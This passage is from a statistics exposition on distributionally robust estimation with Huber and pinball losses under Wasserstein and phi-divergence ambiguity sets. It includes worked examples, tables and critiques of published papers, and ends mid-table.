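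Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if r is positive and the loss is measurable and lies below some Lipschitz function. A positive r leaves slack in the budget because the adversary can choose not to move the data. The loss need not be convex in the data.

### The steepest slope sets the price

Let L be the smallest Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the data point. If λ ≥ L, moving an observation never raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved, so the best z′ is z itself and the potential function equals the loss. If λ < L and the loss is convex, its slope in some direction eventually exceeds λ and stays above it, because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a line. The potential function is then infinite everywhere if the data can take any value.

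The dual is therefore finite only for λ ≥ L, and a larger λ only adds to the cost. At λ = L,

worst-case risk = average loss + rL.

When estimating a centre, L is δ for the Huber loss and max{τ, 1 − τ} for the pinball loss. With δ = 2, the Huber estimate for the sample is 7/3 and the average loss there is 6.87, so the worst-case risk for r = 1 is 6.87 + 2 × 1 = 8.87.

Squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its worst-case risk is infinite for every r > 0. If the adversary moves a fraction a of the mass by r/a, the average movement is r, but the average of half the squared residual rises by roughly r²/(2a), which grows without bound as a shrinks. The type-1 ball also contains distributions with infinite variance, which balls of type 2 and above exclude, as Li and Mao (2022) note in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

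### A penalty on the coefficients

In regression, a data point is a pair (x, y) and the adversary can move both parts. Suppose a norm measures the distance. The dual norm ‖(β, −1)‖∗ is the largest change in the residual y − xᵀβ that a move of length 1 can produce, so L is the steepest slope of the loss times this dual norm. The worst-case risks are

- for Huber regression, the average of h_δ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) plus rδ‖(β, −1)‖∗;
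- for quantile regression, the average pinball loss plus r × max{τ, 1 − τ} × ‖(β, −1)‖∗.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues state both results as convex problems that standard solvers can handle. In the Huber version, they write the loss as least squares with a penalised shift for each label. The objective therefore includes both the shifts the statistician chooses to lower the loss and a penalty for the adversary's moves. This version requires that the data can take any value. The quantile regression version also allows limits on the data, such as non-negative values, and adds two vectors of multipliers per observation to account for the moves that the limits rule out.

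The penalty depends on the distance used. Euclidean distance gives √(1 + ‖β‖²), where ‖β‖ is the Euclidean norm. If the distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, the dual norm is 1 plus the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the lasso penalty plus a constant. One can also weight changes in x and y separately, with distance ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|. The dual norm is then the larger of ‖β‖∗ and 1/κ, so the penalty is constant until ‖β‖∗ exceeds 1/κ.

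As κ goes to infinity, labels can no longer move, and the problem becomes ordinary regularised regression with penalty weight rδ for the Huber loss and r × max{τ, 1 − τ} for the quantile loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call the underlying model counterintuitive because it assumes that every label that will ever occur is already in the sample. If instead the labels can move and the inputs cannot, the penalty is the same for every β, so it does not change the fit.

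For nonlinear models, the method needs a bound on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast predictions can change with the inputs. In a neural network, one such bound is the product of the layers' norms and the Lipschitz constants of their activation functions. Replacing ‖β‖∗ with this product gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk that is usually larger than the exact value. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers.

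### Where the adversary moves the mass

With δ = 2 and r = 1, the adversary can reach the worst-case risk by moving the 18 to 23. The residual at 18 is already on the linear part of the Huber loss, so a move of 5 raises that observation's loss by 10 and the average loss by 2. Moving the 0 to −5 has the same effect, because its residual of −7/3 is also beyond the threshold. Moving a tenth of the mass at 18 to 68 also raises the average loss by 2. The worst-case plan is therefore not unique, but every such plan moves mass outwards from observations at or beyond the threshold. In regression with Euclidean distance, the moves are perpendicular to the fitted line.

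At λ = L, the optimal dual function is the loss itself, so it touches the loss everywhere and does not narrow down these destinations. The restriction on the adversary is that every unit of movement must raise the loss by the full amount L.

If all the residuals are smaller than δ in size, no plan can do this, and no worst-case distribution exists. An observation inside the threshold must first cross a region where the slope is below δ. The adversary gives up less of the increase there when it moves less mass, so it can always do better by sending a smaller share farther. With δ = 20, for example, the estimate is the mean, 5, and the largest residual is 13, so no distribution attains the worst-case increase of 20 that the formula gives.

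| Share of the mass at 18 that moves | Destination | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| all | 23 | 15.5 |
| one tenth | 68 | 19.51 |
| one hundredth | 518 | 19.95 |

The increase approaches 20 but never reaches it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct a sequence of this kind for any convex Lipschitz loss.

For the pinball loss with τ above ½, a worst-case distribution exists only if at least one observation is on or above the prediction, where moving it upward immediately increases the loss at rate τ. For the absolute loss, a worst-case distribution always exists.

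The table also shows how the ball differs from classical robust optimization, in which the adversary can move whole observations but not split them. Moving whole observations raises the risk by at most 15.5 here. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same worst-case risk when some observation lies where the loss is steepest. Otherwise, the ball still leads to a convex problem, but they know of no efficient general method for the problem with whole observations unless the loss is piecewise linear.

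### The estimate of a centre does not change

When there are no inputs, the penalty is rδ for every θ, so the ordinary Huber estimate, 7/3 in the example, minimises the worst-case risk for any radius. Its resistance to the slipped decimal point comes entirely from the Huber loss. For quantiles too, the ball adds a margin to the reported risk but doesn't change the set of optimal forecasts.

This changes if the data have known limits. Suppose no value can exceed 20, and take τ = 0.8 and r = 1. Without the limit, every forecast from 4 to 18 has the same worst-case pinball loss, 3.4. With the limit, forecasts from 13.6 to 19.2 are best, with a worst-case loss of 3.04. A high forecast leaves the adversary little room to move data above it, where each unit of movement adds most to the loss.

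In regression the ball changes the fit by shrinking the coefficients, which is a poor defence against a false observation with an extreme input. In the earlier example with a false point at (20, −20), Huber regression with δ = 2 gave a slope of −0.95 instead of 1. A Euclidean ball with r = 1 changes the slope to −0.93. A larger radius moves it closer to zero but never makes it positive.

### Choosing the radius

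If the ball contains the distribution P that generated the data, every model's worst-case risk is at least its expected loss under P, even if the model was chosen after seeing the data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that, for distributions with light tails and p ≥ 2 inputs, a radius of order n^(−1/(p+1)) is enough for the ball to contain P with a chosen confidence. This radius shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With ten inputs, halving it takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much data. No better rate is possible for general distributions.

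However, the guarantee holds whenever the penalty exceeds the gap between the expected loss and the average loss, even if the ball does not contain P. For a fixed θ, the Huber loss changes at most δ times as fast as the observation, so its standard deviation is at most δσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the data. The standard error of the average loss is then at most δσ/√n. Since the penalty is rδ, a radius of 2σ/√n makes the penalty at least two standard errors for any δ. For the five observations, σ = 6.63 and this radius is about 5.9, so the radius of 1 in these examples is too small to give any guarantee.

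The same idea works for all coefficients in a bounded set at once. For light-tailed data, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove the guarantee with a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. The number of inputs affects the constant but not the exponent, so halving the radius takes roughly four times as much data. They cite work by Jose Blanchet and others showing that radii of order n^(−1/2) are asymptotically optimal, even though such balls are too small to contain P with constant confidence.

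A simulation checked the rate on a classification problem with 20 inputs and between 10 and 1,000 observations, using a Lipschitz loss. The radius chosen by cross-validation, the radius with the lowest test error, and the smallest radius for which the guarantee held in at least 95% of trials all fell roughly as 1/√n.

For absolute loss, the expected error under any distribution in the ball is within r‖(β, −1)‖∗ of the sample average, so it has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit is zero if r‖(β, −1)‖∗ exceeds the sample average. The forecast 2 has an average absolute error of 4.2 on the five observations, so for r = 1 the limits are 3.2 and 5.2.

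These guarantees all apply to the distribution that produced the training data, including any contamination. They cover the clean distribution only if the ball contains it, and a few large errors can move the two distributions far apart. In the example with the slipped decimal point, the ball needs a radius of 356.4 to include the true sample. That radius adds 712.8 to the Huber risk at δ = 2, which makes the bound useless.

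### Absolute loss and outliers in the training data

*A Robust Learning Approach for Regression Models Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2018) uses a Wasserstein ball to protect against outliers in the training data. Chen and Paschalidis wanted to find patients who had received unusually high radiation doses in CT scans, so they needed to model normal doses using records that included abnormal ones. Their method minimises the average absolute residual plus r‖(β, −1)‖∗.

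They argue that a ball with a well-chosen radius includes the clean distribution and excludes the outlying one. If a fraction ε of a large sample comes from an outlying distribution at type-1 distance D from the clean one, the sample is at distance εD from the clean distribution and (1 − ε)D from the outlying one. When ε is below one half, any radius between these two distances works.

Excluding the outlying distribution from the ball does not make the estimate robust. The ball still contains distributions in which the existing outliers are even farther out, and these are among the worst cases. Estimating a centre with absolute loss gives the median at every radius, whether or not the ball excludes the outlying distribution.

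Their theorems do not close this gap. One bounds the expected absolute error on new data by the training error plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√n and does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs, but the new data come from the same contaminated mixture as the training data. Another bounds the error in the coefficients. Chen and Paschalidis describe the bound's rate as 1/n, but its numerator contains the Gaussian width of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, a measure of size that is about 0.8n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

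The experiments are more encouraging. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach for Outlier Detection*, Chen and Paschalidis simulated 300 training observations with 30 inputs, each with a true coefficient of 0.5. The outliers lay 3 to 5 noise standard deviations from the true regression plane. The outliers' inputs either followed the clean distribution, formed a tight cloud at the centre of that distribution, or formed a tight cloud at a random position. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients, averaged over 500 repetitions. Both absolute-loss methods include a penalty, but Huber regression does not.

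| Inputs of the outliers | Share of outliers, distance | Absolute loss, Euclidean ball | Absolute loss, lasso penalty | Huber regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the clean data | 20%, 3 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 2.06 |
| As in the clean data | 30%, 5 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
| Cloud at the centre | 20%, 3 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 2.96 |
| Cloud at the centre | 30%, 5 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 8.77 |
| Cloud at a random position | 20%, 3 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.77 |
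| Cloud at a random position | 30%, 5 | 1.08 | 1.87 | 2.73 |

The method with the Euclidean ball had the smallest error in every setting, and its error hardly grew as the outliers moved farther away. Chen and Paschalidis attribute this to the method's protection against a family of distributions that includes the true one.

The comparison does not establish that. The two absolute-loss methods use the same loss, so the difference between their results comes from the penalty, and the simulation suits the Euclidean one. Among coefficient vectors with a given sum, the Euclidean norm is smallest when all the coefficients are equal, as they are here. Pulling the coefficients towards each other therefore reduces sampling error whether or not there are outliers. An experiment on clean data, or one that gave Huber regression the same penalty, could have separated this effect from robustness, but the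 study included neither. The radius, 21.08, was also the one that best separated outliers from clean points in out-of-sample data, and finding it requires knowing which points are outliers.

The longer paper varies the design, with 20 inputs, 100 training observations and 30% outliers. When all the true coefficients were 0.5 and the outliers had both shifted inputs and shifted labels, the Euclidean version again did best on all four accuracy measures. In another setting, only the inputs were shifted and the labels followed the true relationship, so the outliers were informative. The Euclidean version then did about as well as ridge regression and the elastic net, which use squared loss. When only a few coefficients were nonzero and the largest was 0.05, the version that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients did better than the Euclidean one. It performed about as well as absolute loss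 with an ordinary lasso penalty, as expected, because the two penalties differ only by a constant.

Chen and Paschalidis also report that the penalty √(1 + ‖β‖²) did better than ‖β‖, and they attribute this to the first penalty coming from a model that allows labels to be moved. But both penalties depend only on ‖β‖ and increase with it, so any nonzero fit that one produces is also a fit of the other with a different weight. The difference must therefore come from the weights that the tuning procedure tried and selected. With the penalty ‖β‖, the fitted coefficients were all zero in most cases, which suggests that those weights were too large.

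## Quantile and Huber losses when large moves cost more

A type-1 ball limits the average distance the adversary can move the data to r, so moving a small share of the mass very far can do as much damage as shifting all of it slightly. A type-p ball with p > 1 limits the average p-th power of the distance to r^p, which restricts long moves more tightly. With r = 1 and p = 2, the adversary can still move every observation in the sample 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 by 1 unit, but it can move a single one by only √5, or about 2.24, compared with 5 in the type-1 ball.

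The best attack therefore spreads over the whole sample. Under the type-1 ball, the most robust estimate of a centre was the ordinary Huber estimate and the most robust quantile was the ordinary quantile, but with p > 1 the most robust estimates can differ from these.

### The potential of each loss

For p = 2, the dual problem is to minimise λr² plus the average of φ_λ(sᵢ) over λ, where sᵢ is the residual of observation i and

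φ_λ(s) = sup over t of [ℓ(t) − λ(t − s)²].

Here t is the residual after the adversary's move. If the loss is a single line, ut, then ut − λ(t − s)² is a downward parabola in t that peaks at t = s + u/(2λ), with value us + u²/(4λ). The adversary moves the residual by a distance proportional to the slope u and gains u²/(4λ). Both losses are maxima of lines, so we can add to each line its own gain and then take the maximum.

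Write ρ_τ for the pinball loss. Its two lines have slopes τ and τ − 1, so its potential is

φ_λ(s) = max{τs + τ²/(4λ), (τ − 1)s + (1 − τ)²/(4λ)}.

The steeper line rises more. The kink, where the lines meet, therefore moves from zero to −(2τ − 1)/(4λ), and the height there is τ(1 − τ)/(4λ). In other words,

φ_λ(s) = ρ_τ(s + (2τ − 1)/(4λ)) + τ(1 − τ)/(4λ).

For τ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the kink is at −0.4. A forecast less than 0.4 above an observation is close enough that the adversary gains most by pushing the observation up past the forecast.

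The Huber loss is the maximum of us − u²/2 over |u| ≤ δ. Adding the gain gives

φ_λ(s) = max over |u| ≤ δ of (us − κu²/2), with κ = 1 − 1/(2λ).

If λ > ½, then κ lies between 0 and 1, and the maximum is s²/(2κ) when |s| ≤ κδ and δ|s| − κδ²/2 otherwise. This is another Huber-type loss, with curvature 1/κ = 2λ/(2λ − 1), threshold δ(1 − 1/(2λ)) and the same tail slope δ. For example, with δ = 3 and λ = 1.5, the curvature rises from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold falls from 3 to 2. If the transport penalty λ falls to ½ or below, the term in u² no longer favours small slopes, so the best u is always δ or −δ, and the potential becomes a scaled absolute loss, δ|s|, plus a constant.

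### The Huber estimate moves towards the median

To estimate a centre, we minimise the dual objective over θ and λ together. For λ > ½, the best λ makes the average squared move, (u/(2λ))², equal to r². The robust estimate is then an ordinary Huber estimate with a smaller threshold. For the sample with δ = 3, the results are:

| Radius r | Price λ | Adjusted threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
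| 0 | none | 3 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 2.00 |

When the radius r is about 1.79 or larger, the estimate is the median. When r is small, the worst-case risk is approximately the average loss plus r times the root-mean-square slope, and moving θ towards the bulk of the data reduces the slopes there. The slipped decimal point doesn't change any of these estimates.

The gain in worst-case risk is tiny. At r = 1, it is 11.75 for the robust estimate and 11.76 for the ordinary one.

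### From many dimensions to one

In regression, the adversary moves inputs and labels, but the loss depends only on the residual. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that for linear models nothing is lost by working with the residuals alone. As the data distribution ranges over a type-p ball of radius r, the distribution of y − xᵀβ ranges over exactly the one-dimensional type-p ball of radius

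R = r‖(β, −1)‖∗

around its original distribution. No residual distribution lies outside this smaller ball, because moving a data point by a distance d changes the residual by at most ‖(β, −1)‖∗ × d. Conversely, the adversary can produce any change in the residual by moving the data point in the direction that affects the residual most.

Since the two sets of distributions are identical, the reduction works for any criterion that depends only on the distribution of the residuals. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, use it for worst-case quantiles of a portfolio's loss, which are not linear in the distribution. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, show that with Euclidean distance, the two sets are identical only for linear functions of the data. The worst-case values can still be equal when the sets differ,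 for example for the largest of several linear functions whose coefficients all have the same dual norm. For other nonlinear models, such as most neural networks, the one-dimensional ball generally gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value.

### Worst-case quantile regression

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, use the reduction to solve quantile regression for every p. Write b for the intercept, so that the residual is y − xᵀβ − b. For p = 2, the dual objective is

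λR² + τ(1 − τ)/(4λ) + average of ρ_τ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − b + (2τ − 1)/(4λ)).

The adversary's shift has the same form as a change in the intercept. Minimising over b therefore cancels the shift, and the last term becomes the smallest average pinball loss for that β, whatever λ is. The first two terms are smallest at λ = √(τ(1 − τ))/(2R), where they add up to R√(τ(1 − τ)). So the worst-case problem has the same minimum value and the same slope coefficients as

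minimise over β and b: average of ρ_τ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − b) + c_{τ,p} × r‖(β, −1)‖∗,

with c_{τ,2} = √(τ(1 − τ)). For general p between 1 and infinity, let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

c_{τ,p} = (τ^q(1 − τ) + τ(1 − τ)^q)^(1/q),

which becomes max{τ, 1 − τ} at p = 1 and 2τ(1 − τ) at p = ∞, where no point may move farther than r. For p > 1, the robust intercept is the penalised one plus

(R/q)(τ^q − (1 − τ)^q) × c_{τ,p}^(1−q).

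The correction is zero when p = 1. At τ = 0.9, the values are:

| Order p | Constant c | Intercept correction, in units of R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| ∞ | 0.18 | 0.80 |

For the median, c is ½ and the correction is zero for every p, so the order of the ball makes no difference.

Zhang and colleagues say that p affects only the intercept correction. That is true if the penalty weight c_{τ,p} × r is held fixed, but changing p at a fixed radius r also changes the slopes. At τ = 0.9, a type-2 ball of radius r shrinks the slopes as much as a type-1 ball of radius r/3.

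For p = 2, the correction has the same form as Scarf's ordering rule, with r in place of the standard deviation. A type-2 ball of radius σ around a point mass at μ contains the distributions whose average squared distance from μ is at most σ². For this ball, the robust forecast and worst-case loss are exactly the same as Scarf's.

For the sample at τ = 0.9, the ordinary forecast is 18, with an average pinball loss of 1.3. With r = 1 and p = 2, the robust forecast is 19.33 and its worst-case loss is 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. The adversary moves the top tenth of the mass, which is half of the mass at 18, up by 3 units, and moves everything else down by a third of a unit. The average squared move is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, which uses the whole budget. Keeping the forecast at 18 would give a worst-case loss of 1.71, so the penalised formula gives the worst-case risk only after the intercept has adjusted.

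The higher forecast protects against moderate shifts after the fit, but the slipped decimal point would still raise it to 1,801.33.

### Why the pinball loss is special

The constant c_{τ,p} does not depend on the data, and the quantile function explains why. Let F⁻¹(u) be the u-quantile of the residuals before subtracting the intercept. With the best intercept, the expected pinball loss is

τ × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du over u from τ to 1, minus (1 − τ) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du over u from 0 to τ.

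This is a weighted integral of the quantile function, and the weights are the same for every distribution. In one dimension, the type-p Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p. By Hölder's inequality, moving the distribution a distance R changes the weighted integral by at most R·c_{τ,p}, where c_{τ,p} is the q-norm of the weights. The adversary reaches this limit by moving the upper part of the distribution up and the lower part down, as in the example.

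Wu and colleagues had already derived the penalty in a different form in 2022, using the CVaR deviation. This deviation is the average of the largest 1 − τ share of outcomes minus the overall average, and the weighted integral equals 1 − τ times it. Zhang and colleagues add the intercept correction and a theorem about which losses allow such a penalty.

The uniqueness theorem applies to a convex loss ℓ and a fixed p > 1. Suppose that, for every starting distribution and every radius r, the worst-case value of the smallest expected loss over the intercept is the original value plus c × r, with a constant c > 0. Then ℓ must be a pinball loss, up to a positive factor, a horizontal shift and an added constant. Wu and colleagues show that if the intercept cannot adjust, only linear and absolute losses have an additive penalty for every starting distribution.

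The proof starts with a distribution that puts all its mass at zero. For this distribution, the worst-case value would have to be c × r, so doubling the radius would double it. Zhang and colleagues show that scaling a worst-case distribution must then scale its smallest expected loss by the same factor. For a convex loss, this is possible only if the loss is linear on each side of its minimum.

The Huber loss fails this test. For p = 2, the adversary's best attack on a point mass at zero moves half of it to r and half to −r, which gives a worst-case value of h_δ(r). With δ = 3, the values include h_3(1) = 0.5, h_3(2) = 2 and h_3(6) = 13.5, and no single constant c can produce all three.

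What the theorem rules out for the Huber loss is a penalty r times a fixed constant that works for every distribution and radius. It does not rule out an exact and tractable formulation. From the potential, type-2 Huber regression is to minimise over β, b and κ < 1

r²‖(β, −1)‖∗²/(2(1 − κ)) + average over i of max over |u| ≤ δ of (usᵢ − κu²/2).

This objective is jointly convex, so allowing this attack doesn't make the problem much harder to solve. The theorem also doesn't rule out penalties that depend on the data, such as the root-mean-square slope that appears when r is small.

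*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) also works with the dual because type-2 balls generally have no equivalent penalised form. It derives the limiting error of the estimated coefficients when the inputs are normally distributed and their number grows in proportion to the number of observations. The Huber loss meets the paper's conditions if the ball's radius is small enough, and the limiting error is then found by solving min-max problems with at most four scalar variables.

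### Losses that grow as fast as the transport cost

Earlier exact results for p > 1 mostly concerned losses that grow like the p-th power of the residual. For squared loss and p = 2, the worst-case mean squared residual is

(√(mean squared residual) + R)².

The penalty is additive again, but only after taking the square root. When estimating a centre, R is fixed and the best estimate is still the mean. For the sample with r = 1, the worst-case mean squared residual is (√44 + 1)², or about 58.3. Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for p-th powers of four functions: the absolute residual plus a positive constant, the excess of the residual over a limit, its shortfall below a limit, and the amount by which its absolute value exceeds a tolerance. For whole numbers p, they show that these four functions and their multiples are the only non-negative, convex functions with bounded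 slope that have this property.

Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, obtain such formulas under weaker conditions and without relying on strong duality. They also note that with the square root, the best penalty weight for least squares no longer depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown.

The pinball and Huber losses grow only linearly, so these formulas do not apply to them directly. The square root of the Huber loss has a slope of at most 1/√2, which gives the upper bound (√(average Huber loss) + R/√2)². For the sample with δ = 3, θ = 2.5 and r = 1, this bound is 14.36, while the worst-case risk is 11.76. The type-1 formula also gives an upper bound, because every type-2 ball lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, and its value of 12.5 is tighter.

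### The guarantee on new data

For the type-1 ball, a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, was enough to guarantee the expected loss on new data. Zhang and colleagues prove the same for the pinball loss with the type-p ball for every p, and their result holds for all coefficients and intercepts at once. It requires only that the data have a finite moment of some order above two, whereas the more general guarantees of Wu and colleagues require exponentially decaying tails.

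The rate holds even for p = ∞, although a type-∞ ball is much smaller than a type-1 ball. Moving every residual away from zero by r raises the average pinball loss by at least r × min{τ, 1 − τ}. An attack that moves residuals by r on average raises it by at most r × max{τ, 1 − τ}. A type-∞ ball therefore gives at least as much protection as a type-1 ball if its radius is max{τ, 1 − τ} / min{τ, 1 − τ} times as large, which is 9 times at τ = 0.9.

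The theorem's constants are far too large for choosing r in practice. With 30 inputs, τ = 0.9 and 10,000 observations, one term of the radius is about 183. Zhang and colleagues repeated the radius simulation of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues for quantile regression with p = 2, searching radii between 0.001 and 2. The cross-validated, best and smallest valid radii again fell roughly as 1/√n.

### Does the intercept correction help?

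Raising the intercept lowers the expected pinball loss as long as less than a share τ of new observations fall below the prediction. Quantile regression tends to predict too low at high τ when there are few observations for each input, because the fit follows the sample too closely. Shrinking the slopes does not fully correct this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the correction with 30 inputs, true coefficients between 1 and 5, and normal noise with standard deviation 5. They compared robust quantile regression at τ = 0.9 and p = 2 with the matching penalised version, which has no intercept correction. Over 100 runs, the robust version had a lower loss on 10,000 new observations when the training sample had 50 or 100 observations. With 200, its average loss was still lower, but by less.

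The intercepts show how large the correction is. The 0.9-quantile of the noise is 6.41, and the table gives the average estimates for a radius of 1/√n.

| Training observations | Quantile regression | Penalised | Robust, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 4.44 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 5.40 | 7.63 |
| 200 | 6.00 | 6.12 | 7.73 |

With 100 or more observations, the robust intercept is farther from 6.41 than the penalised one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the asymmetry of the pinball loss, which at τ = 0.9 is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. Errors in the slopes probably contribute too, because they spread out the residuals on new data, so the best intercept for the fitted slopes is typically higher than the quantile of the noise alone.

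In another experiment, with τ = 0.7 and mostly zero coefficients, all the robust versions beat ordinary quantile regression in small samples. When the distance was the largest change in any coordinate, p = 1 did worst and p = ∞ did better. At the same radius, the penalty is 0.7 r‖(β, −1)‖∗ for p = 1 and 0.42 r‖(β, −1)‖∗ for p = ∞, and the larger penalty shrank the p = 1 coefficients almost to zero. A smaller radius for p = 1 would have given the same slopes as p = ∞, so the result does not show that p = ∞ is a better model of the adversary.

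The comparisons also leave out a simpler remedy, which is to fit the penalised slopes and then set the intercept on held-out data. That would correct the coverage without making the size of the correction depend on the slope penalty.

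## Biased samples: reweighting the data, with a function as the dual variable

The transport adversaries changed the values in the data. A biased sample may instead contain correct values in the wrong proportions, as when people in poor health answer a survey more often than others. The adversary for this problem keeps the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 18 and changes their weights, which are normally one fifth each. For example, it can double the weight of the 18 but cannot move the 18 to 23.

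### A budget for reweighting

Let wᵢ be the weight of observation i relative to its usual weight of 1/n, so that the w's average to 1. One common restriction, which Blanchet and colleagues describe as a budget for reweighting, requires the adversary to keep the average of φ(wᵢ) at or below r. Here φ is a convex function whose lowest value is φ(1) = 0. Statisticians call this average a φ-divergence. The choice φ(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence, and φ(w) = w log w − w + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

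Let ℓᵢ be the loss of a fixed model on observation i. The adversary maximises the average of wᵢℓᵢ under two constraints, so the dual has two multipliers: η for the requirement that the weights average to 1, and λ ≥ 0 for the budget. For any permitted weights,

average of wᵢℓᵢ ≤ η + λr + average of [wᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) − λφ(wᵢ)],

because the terms in η cancel and the unspent budget is never negative. On the right, each weight appears only in its own term, so we can maximise over each one separately. Let φ*(t) be the largest value of wt − φ(w) over w ≥ 0, which is the conjugate of φ. The dual problem is then to minimise, over η and λ,

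η + λr + average of λφ*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if r is positive, φ is continuous at 1, and the expected loss under the original weights is not minus infinity. For the two divergences above, an observation gains weight exactly when its loss exceeds η.

Squared loss has an infinite worst-case risk over every type-1 Wasserstein ball. Its worst-case risk is finite when the adversary can only reweight the sample, because no weighted average can exceed the largest loss in the sample. The χ² and Kullback–Leibler balls contain only such reweightings, but a total variation ball can also contain distributions that put mass on new values, because its function φ(w) = ½|w − 1| grows slowly enough. Kuhn and colleagues show that the dual then has an extra constraint. η + λ/2 must be at least as large as every possible loss, including losses at values outside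 the sample, so the worst-case risk is infinite for an unbounded loss.

For the χ²-divergence, φ*(t) is t + t²/4 when t ≥ −2. If no weight reaches zero, the dual objective is the average loss plus λr plus the average of (ℓᵢ − η)²/(4λ). The best η is the average loss, and with the best λ the worst-case risk is

average loss + √r × standard deviation of the losses.

At θ = 5, the sample's squared losses have a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 63. With r = 0.1, the adversary raises the weight of the observation 18 from 0.2 to 0.33, and the risk rises from 44 to 63.9.

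### The Huber function in the variance expansion

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the same formula holds approximately for other smooth divergences when r is small and the loss is bounded. The error is small compared with √r if φ has second derivative 2 at w = 1. To bound the worst-case risk from above, they need an upper bound on φ*, and therefore a lower bound on φ.

Near w = 1, φ(w) is close to (w − 1)², but this parabola may rise above φ farther out, since some divergences grow only linearly. Because φ is convex, its slope never decreases, so outside a small interval around 1 it stays above the straight lines that continue the parabola from the interval's edges. The parabola and these lines form the Huber function 2h_ε(w − 1), which is a lower bound on φ once it is reduced by a factor that tends to 1 as the interval shrinks. Here ε is the half-width of the interval, not the contaminated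 fraction.

Here the Huber function measures how far a weight is from 1, and the model's own loss can be any bounded function. The Huber function's conjugate is quadratic on an interval and infinite outside it, so the dual reduces to the χ² calculation as long as (ℓᵢ − η)/λ stays inside the interval. This condition holds when r is small, because the loss is bounded and the best λ grows like 1/√r.

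### The average of the largest losses

Instead of a budget, the adversary may face a fixed cap on each relative weight, 1/β, with β between 0 and 1. The charge is then zero for weights from 0 to 1/β and infinite for larger ones, so φ*(t) is max(t, 0)/β. The multiplier λ drops out, and the dual problem is to minimise over η

η + (1/β) × average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0).

Apart from terms that do not depend on η, this is the average pinball loss of ℓᵢ − η at level 1 − β, divided by β. The best η is therefore the (1 − β)-quantile of the losses. The minimum is the average of the largest fraction β of the losses, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published this way of computing it in 2000. For a convex loss, the objective is jointly convex in θ and η, so a single minimisation finds both.

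At θ = 5 and β = 0.4, the worst case puts half the mass on the observation 18 and half on the observation 0, so the risk is (169 + 25)/2 = 97. Setting β = 0.8 gives the earlier example, in which the adversary deletes one of the five observations.

### Weights between 1/Γ and Γ

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, also set a lower limit on the weights, so the adversary cannot give anyone zero weight. Every relative weight must lie between 1/Γ and Γ, for some Γ ≥ 1. If Γ = 2, a given kind of person may be between half and twice as common in the population as in the sample.

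The expected loss is linear in the weights, so the adversary gives weight Γ to the largest losses and 1/Γ to the rest. The weights must average to 1, so if a share s of the data has weight Γ, then Γs + (1 − s)/Γ = 1, which gives s = 1/(Γ + 1). The cutoff between the two groups is therefore the Γ/(Γ + 1)-quantile of the losses.

In the dual, φ*(t) is now Γt for positive t and t/Γ for negative t. Write L for the loss, a for the multiplier η, and (L − a)₊ for the larger of L − a and zero. The dual problem is to minimise over a the average of

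Γ⁻¹L + (1 − Γ⁻¹)a + (Γ − Γ⁻¹)(L − a)₊.

Sahoo and colleagues call this the RU loss, after Rockafellar and Uryasev. With ρ_τ for the pinball loss, it can be rearranged as

L + (Γ − Γ⁻¹) × ρ_τ(L − a), with τ = Γ/(Γ + 1).

The pinball loss therefore appears in the robust objective whichever loss L is used to measure the model's errors. Minimising over a fits a quantile to the losses, and the pinball term at the minimum equals the most the adversary can raise the risk.

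For the sample with squared loss and Γ = 2, each observation's weight must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. One third of the mass, or one and two thirds of the five observations, gets double weight. The largest loss therefore gets 0.4, and the second largest gets 0.3.

| Observation | Squared error at θ = 7.9 | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.41 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 47.61 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 34.81 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 15.21 | 0.1 |
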